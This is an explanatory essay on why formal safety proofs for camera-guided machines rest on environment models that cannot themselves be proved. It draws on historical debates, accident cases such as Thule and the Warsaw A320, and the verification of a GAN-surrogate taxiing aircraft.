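# Why formal perception guarantees rest on unverifiable models of the physical world

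## What a proof about a camera-based system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases tried, a proof covers every case that fits its premises. Computer scientists first applied the method to programs and circuits, and later to cyber-physical systems, in which software steers a moving machine such as a train, robot, aircraft or car. Many of these machines now navigate with a camera and a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of parameters that engineers fit to example data. The network turns each image into an estimate of a position or a distance.

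A proof about a camera-based system has to start from a mathematical description of the camera and whatever may be in front of it. The proof holds for this description, called the environment model, which stands in for the real sensor and surroundings. People have to take measurements to find out whether the model fits the real camera and road.

### The loop and the sensor function

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a camera-guided machine into four parts. A sensor takes an image. A perception component, usually a neural network, uses the image to estimate the machine's state, which is the handful of numbers that describe its situation. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance to the obstacle and the speed are enough. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics (the physics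 of the vehicle) determine the next state. The sensor then takes another image, and the cycle, called the closed loop, repeats.

A wrong distance estimate leads to a wrong command, which puts the car somewhere it would not otherwise have been, and the next image is taken from there. Because errors feed back in this way, the property to prove is that the whole loop brings the car to rest before the distance reaches zero, from every starting state in some set. Knowing how often the network is right on a collection of photographs is not enough to establish this.

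To state such a property exactly, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the sensor as a function

o = h(s, ξ)

where s is the state, o is the observation (here an image), and ξ stands for lighting, weather and everything else outside the state that affects the picture. One turn of the loop is then

next state = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

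F gives the change in the state when the controller does nothing. The function u contains both the perception network and the controller, B specifies which of the state's numbers the command affects, ε is a physical disturbance, and δ is the length of a time step. Since ξ and ε can take many values, one state can lead to many possible next states. In reachability analysis, a verifier (a program that carries out such proofs) computes a set that is certain to contain all of them, then repeats the calculation from that set until the car has stopped or the set includes a collision.

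Most of the symbols in that equation have a definition that a verifier can use. F describes the car with school physics. The function u may be enormous, which makes the computation slow, but all its parameters are known. But h has no such definition. In the braking system that Akinwande and colleagues study, even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, all of which depend on the distance and on ξ. They note that a camera has no closed-form description, meaning that nobody has a formula for calculating the pixels from the distance and the weather.

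Other researchers report the same gap. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) say in *NNLander-VeriF* that a central challenge of verification is the lack of mathematical models relating an aircraft's state to its camera images. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) say they know of no established method for mathematically describing the range of images a system might meet in the real world.

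Optics is a mature science, and a computer can work out the image of one known object under one known light quite well. The difficulty is in describing ξ, which includes the height of the sun, dirt on the lens, a wet road, the paint on the obstacle and the shadow of a tree. The proof has to hold for every ξ in some set, and nobody can write down the set of everything that might happen in front of a car. Mitra and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty. It is unrealistic to specify a lane marking in terms of pixel colours, though it is easy to say how far the car is from the middle of the lane.

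The verifier therefore replaces h with a perception surrogate, a function g(s, z) that does have a definition. The surrogate produces an image for each state s, and its extra input z, the latent, varies the image while the state stays the same, as ξ does in the world. A surrogate can be a neural network trained on camera images or a geometric construction of the scene. (Some proofs leave out images altogether and assume a perception contract, a limit on how far the estimate may lie from the truth.) After the substitution, every symbol has a mathematical meaning and the proof can begin, but the real camera no longer appears in it. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the system with the surrogate and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera.

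### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, three researchers at the University of Florida, proposed a compact way to write down what is missing in November 2025. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish the model m, the materials x that engineers used at design time (training images, calibration logs), the real system w, and the environment e in which that system operates. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, and the scheme is

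if Ĝ holds of (m, x), and A holds of (w, e, m, x), then G holds of (w, e).

The proof establishes the first condition. For a camera-based system, the second amounts to a claim of model validity, meaning that the model matches reality closely enough for the abstract guarantee to hold for the real system.

For safety guarantees, control theorists have defined exactly how closely a model must match the real system, a condition they call reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as conformant if, at every time step and for every test case, the set of outputs that the model can reach contains the set that the target system can reach. If none of the model's possible outputs is unsafe, then none of the real outputs is unsafe either, because the model's outputs include them all. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*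 (2026) ranks this as the weakest of the three conformance relations that it reviews, but it is still enough to transfer safety properties verified by reachability analysis. The model may allow many behaviours that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do. A model that deliberately allows extra behaviours is called conservative.

Computer scientists made versions of the following argument about proofs and cameras long before neural networks were involved.

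1. A safety proof for a camera-based machine is a proof about a mathematical model, in which g stands where the machine has h.
2. The thing people want to know is whether the machine is safe, and that is a statement about a physical camera on a physical vehicle in the places where it drives.
3. The proof supports this statement only in combination with the model-validity claim.
4. The model-validity claim compares the model with a physical object. Deduction draws out the consequences of definitions and axioms. A camera bolted to a car does not consist of definitions, so facts about it enter a derivation only as premises, which somebody has either observed or supposed.
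5. Hence no proof discharges the model-validity claim, and confidence in the operational guarantee can borrow nothing from the proof to make up for weak evidence that the model fits.

The proof depends most on the fourth premise, which one could try to support with a deeper proof. Deriving the camera's behaviour from a model of its lens, its sensor chip and the physics of light might be very useful, but the derivation would then rest on the claim that this lens and this chip match the deeper model. Platzer (2019) illustrates the problem in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* with the theorem prover that his group built. If somebody takes a verified model of a bouncing ball, renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and runs the proof again, the proof succeeds, but no car is any safer. A better model helps, but somebody then has to argue that it is a good one.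 Since further models only add to what needs justifying, as Platzer observes, the justification must eventually rest on a measurement.

### A car that brakes too late

A small example shows how a car can crash even though the proof about it is correct. The braking force and timing come from an emergency-braking benchmark that Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak introduced in 2025 and that Akinwande and colleagues use to test their own method. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking, and full braking adds 5.40 m/s², for a total of 7.93 m/s². The controller acts 20 times a second. The rest of the example is simplified for illustration. The car travels at a steady 15 m/s towards an obstacle far ahead. At each check, it brakes fully if the camera's estimate of the distance is 20 m or less, and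 once it starts braking it continues until it stops.

From 15 m/s the car needs 15² / (2 × 7.93) ≈ 14.19 m to stop, and it travels 15 / 20 = 0.75 m between checks. Suppose the environment model assumes only that the camera never overestimates the distance by more than 5 m. At the first check where the true distance is 15 m or less, the estimate is at most 20 m, so the car is braking by then at the latest. The true distance at that check is still more than 14.25 m, because it was more than 15 m at the previous check. Since the car needs 14.19 m, it stops at least about 6 cm short of the obstacle. The same proof works for any limit on the overestimate up to 20 − 0.75 − 14.19 = 5.06 m.

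Suppose the sun is low behind the obstacle and the camera's distance estimate is 7 m too long. The estimate reaches 20 m when the car is actually 13 m away, and the car may travel up to 0.75 m further before the next check. If it brakes from 13 m, it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 7.93 × 13) ≈ 4.3 m/s. With the longest delay between checks, it hits at about 5.5 m/s.

| Constant overestimate | True distance when braking starts | Outcome |
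|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 19.25 to 20 m | stops with 5.1 to 5.8 m to spare |
| 5 m | 14.25 to 15 m | stops with 0.06 to 0.8 m to spare |
| 7 m | 12.25 to 13 m | hits the obstacle at 4.3 to 5.5 m/s |

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the overestimate staying within the limit, and that evening the camera's overestimate exceeded it. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the abstract guarantee held but the assumption failed, so the proof implied nothing about the car.

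Platzer's ModelPlex method is a partial remedy. It generates small programs, called monitors, that run on the machine and compare sensor measurements with what the verified model permits. When the two disagree, the monitor switches to a safe fallback. Most of the proof is done in advance, and the measurements supply the links to reality that, in Platzer's words, are "unprovable offline". This is an improvement because the model no longer has to be right about every future drive, as long as a monitor detects in time when it is wrong.

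But a monitor needs measurements that it can trust, and in the braking example the camera is the only source of distance. In the model, the distance shrinks by 0.75 m between checks. If the estimate is always 7 m too long, the readings are 30, 29.25 and 28.5 m while the true distances are 23, 22.25 and 21.5 m. A monitor that compared successive readings would not detect the error, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels it. Platzer mentions an extension of the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. Mitra and colleagues describe the general difficulty that the true state is not available while the machine is running. Adding a radar would help the car in the example considerably, but its owner would then depend on a claim about the radar.

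### Unprovable, but open to testing

Observation can still show that a model does not fit. Li and colleagues count a claim as an assumption only if observation could show it to be false and some possible arrangement of system and world would make it true. The claim about the braking car easily meets both conditions. Someone can drive the car towards obstacles at surveyed distances, in many kinds of light, and record the distance estimates, and a single overestimate of 6 m would refute the claim.

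The test drives cannot establish the claim for drives that nobody made. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* explains that, in general, engineers can check conformance for a finite number of measurements but cannot prove it, because the set of everything a real system can do is not available for comparison. The measurements still support a weaker, quantitative claim. Suppose that the car makes 3,000 independent approaches and never overestimates by more than 5 m. If the true rate of larger overestimates were one in 1,000 or higher, the probability of this record would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report guarantees in roughly this form, with one figure for the risk on a given run (here one in 1,000) and another for the confidence in the data behind it (here 95%).

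The 95% figure also depends on the 3,000 approaches being a fair sample of the conditions in which the car will later drive. If the test drives took place in summer and customers drive the car through a Norwegian winter, the figure no longer applies. This difference between the conditions of data collection and those of use is called a distribution shift. Engineers can test for it too, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points to several ways of quantifying whether a probabilistic model is valid, some of which work while the system is running.

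The model-validity claim is not probably false just because models simplify. Mitra and colleagues say that models are in general only approximations of the real world, but safety requires only that the real errors stay within the model's limit, and even a crude model can meet that requirement. If a camera's errors are mostly under a metre, a limit of 5 m may very well hold on every road the car will ever use. However, a looser limit makes safety harder to prove. Had the engineers wanted to allow for errors of 6 m, the braking rule in the example would have had no proof, and they would have needed a rule that brakes earlier.

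A machine can satisfy a theorem's guarantee even when the model is false. The ball in Platzer's verified model loses no energy when it bounces. Real balls lose some, so a monitor that compared a real ball with the model would report a violation. Platzer proves that the modeled ball, dropped from rest, never goes below the ground or above the height it fell from, and this is also true of real balls. When the model-validity claim fails, the proof is no longer a reason to believe the operational guarantee, but the guarantee may still be true for other reasons.

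### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers state the claims about sensors and surroundings on which so much depends. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (methods that check or correct a system during operation). From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume", and left out statements too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. They sorted the assumptions under 14 tags and applied 637 tags in all, since one assumption could carry several.

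Assumptions about sensing (noise, delay, calibration) and perception (the reliability of a trained detector) together make up 8.5% of the tags, or about 54. The most common tag, at 35.5%, covers properties of the chosen mathematical representation. Another 14.3% are explicit statements that the model is faithful to the physical system over some range of operation. Safety is the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that authors often leave the link between reliable perception and safety unstated.

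That reading is plausible, though the 8.5% alone doesn't establish it. Akinwande and colleagues point out that much of the verification literature concerns systems whose controller receives the exact state, so that h(s, ξ) is simply s. Such papers have no perception network to make assumptions about. Exact knowledge of the state is arguably a very strong sensing assumption, but leaving it unstated is different from forgetting to mention the camera. Li and colleagues also caution that people did the tagging by hand, and that the broad tag for mathematical representation may have absorbed assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. Their search terms probably brought in too many papers on modelling and too few on perception. Some gaps may come from page limits and writing habits, and engineers who deploy a system may have checked things that no paper mentions. The counts cover only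 the assumptions written down in one sample of papers and don't show how many of them were true.

The survey contains examples of well-stated sensing assumptions. Yang and Ozay's controller has to cope with missing measurements, and its safety guarantee holds if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m. Anyone with a log of the sensor can check that. Li and colleagues ask others to do the same by stating limits on noise, dropouts and delay, minimum detection rates for the objects that matter, and a short analysis of how the result changes when those limits are loosened. The table above gives such an analysis for the braking car. It shows that the guarantee stops holding at an overestimate of about 5.1 m, and somebody would have to compare that figure with the camera's errors on the road.

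## Systems that met their specification and failed in the world

Computer scientists worried about the gap between a proof and a physical machine decades before anyone tried to verify a neural network. In the 1980s they argued about radars, missiles and airport control programs. The sensors in these systems were much simpler than a camera, but assumptions about those sensors still failed.

### The moon over Thule

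On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe it, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, whose echo the designers had not predicted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, some accounts describe the staff calmly checking the system, while others describe something close to panic. The radar was working and had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon in the right place for an attack. The mistake was treating any such echo as missiles.

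Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, presented *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) to a meeting of physicians on accidental nuclear war. He argued that people could not sleep more easily even if computer scientists proved the programs in automatic launch systems correct. Designers make a model of the world before they write a program, and they have to leave most things out of it because nobody can calculate with everything. For a program that administers a drug, they may represent the patient by weight, age and sex, and ignore the patient's taste in music. But the drug goes into a real patient, who has all the properties that the designers left out.

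To prove a program correct, a computer scientist writes a specification, a formal description of what the program should achieve, and shows that the program satisfies it. Both the program and the specification use the terms of the designers' model. The proof therefore shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, so Smith wanted his colleagues to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

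Such a proof can miss two kinds of error. The specification may not express what its author wants. Suppose it requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C satisfies it, although the author was hoping to get 2 and 7 from 14. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. The other kind of error is in the model, which may omit something important, as the radar designers' model omitted the moon.

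Nobody had proved the 1960 system correct, so Smith's claim about the alarm is conditional. He says that even if somebody had written a specification and a proof, there is no reason to believe that the problem with the moon would have come to light. This may be slightly too strong. Smith also says that trying to construct a proof forces people to set out their whole model, and that they often find mistakes as they do so. An engineer who had to write "any large object that rises over this horizon is a missile" might well have thought of the moon. But that thought would have come from the engineer's knowledge of the sky, and the proof would have gone through without it.

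Smith also complained that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. The conformance relations described in the previous section now supply part of one. He also made a point that applies directly to perception surrogates: a simulation is built from the same kind of model as the specification, so it tests the program against the model but doesn't test the model itself. Testing the model requires running the program where it will be used. This was a serious difficulty for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned US missile shield, which was expected to need at least 10 million lines of code and couldn't be tried out in a real nuclear war.

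### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Smith's objection concerns the world outside the computer. Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical claim, which covered the computer as well. His article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* started a dispute that ran for months. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He recounts that program verification began from a statement by Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found out from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

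Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, denied this. An algorithm is an abstract procedure whose properties follow from its definition, so a proof can settle them conclusively. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is something a machine can execute. The result of executing it depends on chips and voltages, whose behavior people know only from experience. A proof about a running program therefore needs premises about the machine and can be no more certain than those premises. Fetzer called this "relative" verification, as opposed to the "absolute" verification possible for algorithms. He concluded that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The argument about cameras in the previous section relies on the same step.

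In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the magazine, ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that researchers in the field did not promise an absolute guarantee for programs running on hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They added that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such promises, in publications he had cited. He also denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. On that reading, the two sides disagreed mainly about what verifiers had claimed, and much less about what a proof can do.

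Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, has a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) observes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, which holds whatever happens, then one step of logic verifies a real program on real hardware. This refutes the claim in its most sweeping form, but the dispute was about specifications that give some information about the machine, which a logical truth does not.

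Bevier, Young and a colleague also named Smith gave a more substantial reply, which Barwise reports. They proposed to describe the computer down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical function AND, but they considered the difference too small to matter. They argued that anyone who denied that the function describes the gate would have to deny that mathematics can describe anything physical, which would make physics impossible too. They saw verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the editor had asked to put the quarrel in perspective, likewise treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly. In their view, it shows that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

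Barwise largely sides with the verifiers. He warns against what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, and he agrees that people usually cannot prove that a model fits. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still rely on it with good reason. He says models of computers are in "above average shape" because people designed the machines and know quite well how they work.

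Barwise's reply seems right for computers. A manufacturer designs a gate to behave like AND, tests the chips and throws away the ones that don't, so the close fit between model and object takes a lot of deliberate work. But the reply doesn't extend to objects that nobody made to fit a program's model, such as the moon in the radar example. The people who defended verification against Fetzer were mostly defending proofs about what happens inside the computer.

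### World, specification and requirement

John McCarthy, who had published one of the first papers on proving programs correct, thought that discussions of verification were bound to end in confusion unless they separated what a program does from what happens as a result. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, uses the example of a program that controls airport landings. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and might require it to clear an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on whether the sensors detect the aircraft correctly, the radio works, the pilots obey, and no other aircraft are nearby. McCarthy took his names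 for the two kinds of specification from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes commanding somebody to do something from getting him to do it.

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who studied how engineers write requirements for software, gave this distinction a general form:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. S is the specification, which describes the machine's behavior only in terms of the signals it receives and sends. W contains the assumptions about how the world behaves, including how those signals relate to what people care about. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. A separate proof can show that the program satisfies S.

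In a much simplified version of the Thule radar case, the requirement R is that the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming. The specification S is that it sounds only when the radar receives a strong echo from beyond the horizon, and the assumption W about the world is that only missiles return such an echo. R follows from W and S, and the equipment may satisfy S perfectly, but W is false whenever the moon rises in front of the antenna. W has the same role as the assumption A in the scheme of Li and colleagues.

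### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The aircraft had been in working order before the landing. Its control logic kept two of the three braking systems locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, as its designers had intended for an aircraft still in the air.

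An A320 slows down with ground spoilers, reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and the reversers redirect the thrust of the engines forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the logic released them only under conditions that were supposed to show that the aircraft had landed:

- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h).
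- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The wheel brakes had a separate rule, which required the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal as a precaution. The wind had since swung round behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels came down first. The runway was 2,800 m long, and the flight recorder shows the following sequence.

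| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | right main gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | crew select full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | left main gear compresses and the lock opens |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers fully extended |
| about 13 | about 1,830 m | 136 knots | wheel brakes begin to work |
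| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | aircraft hits the embankment |

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R is that the spoilers and reversers work when the aircraft has landed and stay locked while it is flying. The two conditions in the list are S, and the aircraft satisfied them exactly. The designers needed two assumptions in W to get from S to R. The first was that an aircraft with a heavy load on both main gears, or with all its main wheels turning fast, is on the ground, which was true at Warsaw. The second was that an aircraft on the ground will very soon have that load or wheel speed, which was false at Warsaw for nine seconds and 755 m of runway.

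It was false because both signs of a landing were missing. The load was missing because the aircraft was leaning to the right and moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight. The investigators concluded that the landing gears could compress far enough only once the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots.

The wheel-speed condition ought to have covered such a light touchdown, since wheels that touch a dry runway spin up almost at once. But on a film of water, a lightly loaded tyre can slide without turning much, which is called aquaplaning. The spoilers stayed down until the left gear compressed, so the wheels on at least one side cannot have reached 72 knots before then. It is unclear from the recorded data how much of this was due to sliding and how much to the left wheels being clear of the runway, so the rain may not explain all nine seconds. Even after both gears were firmly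 down, about four more seconds passed before the wheels were turning fast enough for the brakes to work.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway, with little to spare, if all three systems had been available from first contact. At that point it was moving at 87.5 m/s with 2,030 m of runway left, so it needed an average deceleration of 87.5² / (2 × 2,030) ≈ 1.9 m/s² to stop on the runway. When the lock opened, it was moving at 79.2 m/s with 1,275 m left and needed 79.2² / (2 × 1,275) ≈ 2.5 m/s². The investigators put the average it achieved at about 2.1 m/s², more than the first figure but less than the second.

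The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots could see the tailwind on a display and could have aborted the landing. The report lists the braking logic, along with gaps in the operations manual, among the features that limited what the crew could do. The false assumption was therefore only one of several things that had to go wrong, and it would have been hard to replace. If one compressed gear had been enough to open the lock, the aircraft could have begun braking at 770 m, but a single faulty switch might then have released the spoilers in flight. A proof that the software satisfied S could not have helped with this choice, which depends on how aircraft actually land in bad weather.

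### Bugs around verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that, unlike the radar and the A320, had machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system consists of several computers that keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages are lost or one of the computers crashes. The rules for doing this, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program. The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each, and their developers had proved that the code implemented its protocol correctly.

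Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications and ran the systems with a tool that disturbed the network and the disk, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting a write halfway. Whenever they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they reported their findings to the developers, who confirmed nearly all of them. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
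|---|---|---|
| shim layer (code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | a server deletes its old backup before it has saved the new one |
| specification | 2 | a check in a test program tests a condition that is always true |
| verification tools | 3 | a tool overlooks that the prover has crashed and reports success |
| protocol | 0 | |

Chapar's bugs show the pattern of W, S ⊢ R in a system without radar or runways. Its proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When an old message arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data, so a user could read the reply to a request and then fail to find the request. The developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the communication properties stated in their model. They were right,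 but users would still have received wrong results.

In Verdi, one of the 11 bugs was in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a verified function on the server helping it ran out of memory and crashed that server. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

The bugs in the specifications and tools weakened the proofs, though they did not make the running servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server no longer recognised repeated requests and might carry out the same one twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and as they understood the property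 they had set out to prove, it did not include that requirement. The worst bug in the tools caused IronFleet's build program to accept any code, including a program that asserted a falsehood.

The zero for protocol bugs in the last row is the study's best evidence that proofs work. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for such bugs. For comparison, they collected 555 bug reports from a single year on four widely used distributed systems without proofs, and 12 of these concerned the protocol. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Comparing proportions is a little safer. The unverified systems had 12 protocol bugs and 46 in communication, recovery and data logging, where most of the shim-layer bugs occurred. At that ratio, one would expect about three protocol bugs alongside the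 11 in the verified systems' shim layers. Finding none is encouraging, though with such small numbers it could be luck. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three verified systems, had no shim-layer bugs either.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another mistake that happens to hide it. The shim layer lacks this redundancy, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a bug. The proofs seem to have removed errors of reasoning about the protocol, which are among the hardest to find by other means. They did not protect against false assumptions about networks, disks and memory, which caused most of the remaining bugs.

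Fonseca and colleagues recommend writing down what the verified code expects of its surroundings and testing exactly that. Their test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding the bugs, so the figure doesn't show how well the kit would do on a new system. The approach is clearly practical for software of this kind. The code at the boundary came to a few hundred lines, and under the network's rules a message can be lost, duplicated or delayed, so a tester can produce each of these faults on purpose.

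There is no comparable list of what can go wrong with a camera. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that a traditional control system can read the state of its surroundings directly from its sensors. A self-driving car uses machine learning to infer that state from images, and in their view nobody can guarantee that what it infers is accurate.

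## A taxiing aircraft whose camera is replaced by an image generator

Nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a camera, but examples are easy to collect. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on such examples and used it in place of the camera in a safety proof. Their test case was an aircraft steering itself along a runway. Other researchers have since used both the method and the test case. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) say they build on the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, which also presents the emergency-braking benchmark.

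### The aircraft and its controller

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer built the controller before the proof existed, in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They built it for a Cessna 208B, a small propeller aircraft, in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. The state consists of the crosstrack position p, which is the distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction.

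Each picture is 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and divides it into 128 boxes. For each box it keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels that still shows the painted lines and hardly changes when the whole scene gets brighter or darker. A network with only 32 artificial neurons in its hidden layers estimates p and θ from this image. TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for the same kind of task, has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

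In the version that researchers verify, the controller turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle φ, and two equations describe how the aircraft moves in a time step Δt:

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂

next p = p + v·Δt·sin θ

next θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s, and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m. Angles are in degrees, so an aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of 3.7° back towards the centre if the estimates are right.

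Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about 1 m away. Proving that the aircraft stays close to the centreline would still require a formal definition of the camera.

### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from X-Plane along a 200 m stretch of one runway and reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels. Modelling only the reduced images does not weaken the proof, because the controller reduces its images in the same way.

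They used the images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns a few random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both generated images and images from the data, and estimates how likely each one is to have come from the data. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more images correctly, and the generator to make the discriminator misclassify more of the generated ones. If training goes well, the generated images become so similar to the data that the discriminator does little better than chance. This GAN is conditional, which means that both networks also receive a label. The label is the aircraft's state, so the generator produces a view of the runway from a given position and angle.

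This generator takes two random numbers, called latents. The state does not include how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway, so at the same p and θ there can be either a centreline dash or a gap between dashes in front of the aircraft. The latents have to account for this difference.

The first generator was a deep convolutional network, a design that works well for images, but it was too large to verify easily. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network to reproduce its output, a procedure called distillation. The images in the proof come from this smaller network, which imitates the larger one, which in turn was trained to imitate a flight simulator.

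Finally, they connected the small generator to the controller, so that its pixels go into the network that estimates p and θ. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latents), few enough for existing verification tools to handle.

### Computing where the aircraft can go

A computer cannot check infinitely many states individually, so Katz and colleagues divided them into a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. In Cai and colleagues' account of the benchmark, the grid covers 11 m on either side of the centreline and heading errors of up to 30° in either direction. Each cell is about 17 cm wide and covers about 0.47° of heading error. For each cell, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every value of the latents. From these bounds, the equations of motion give a rectangle that is certain to contain the aircraft's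 state one second later. Every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a possible successor.

In one cell, p is between 4.98 and 5.16 m and θ is between 0° and 0.47°. If, for illustration, the verifier bounds the steering angle between −4.5° and −3°, then one second later, calculated in 20 steps of 0.05 s, θ is between −4.5° and −2.5° and p is between 4.80 and 5.07 m. This rectangle overlaps 3 cells in one direction and 5 in the other, so the original cell has 15 possible successors. In an example Cai and colleagues worked through with the real networks, one cell had 18.

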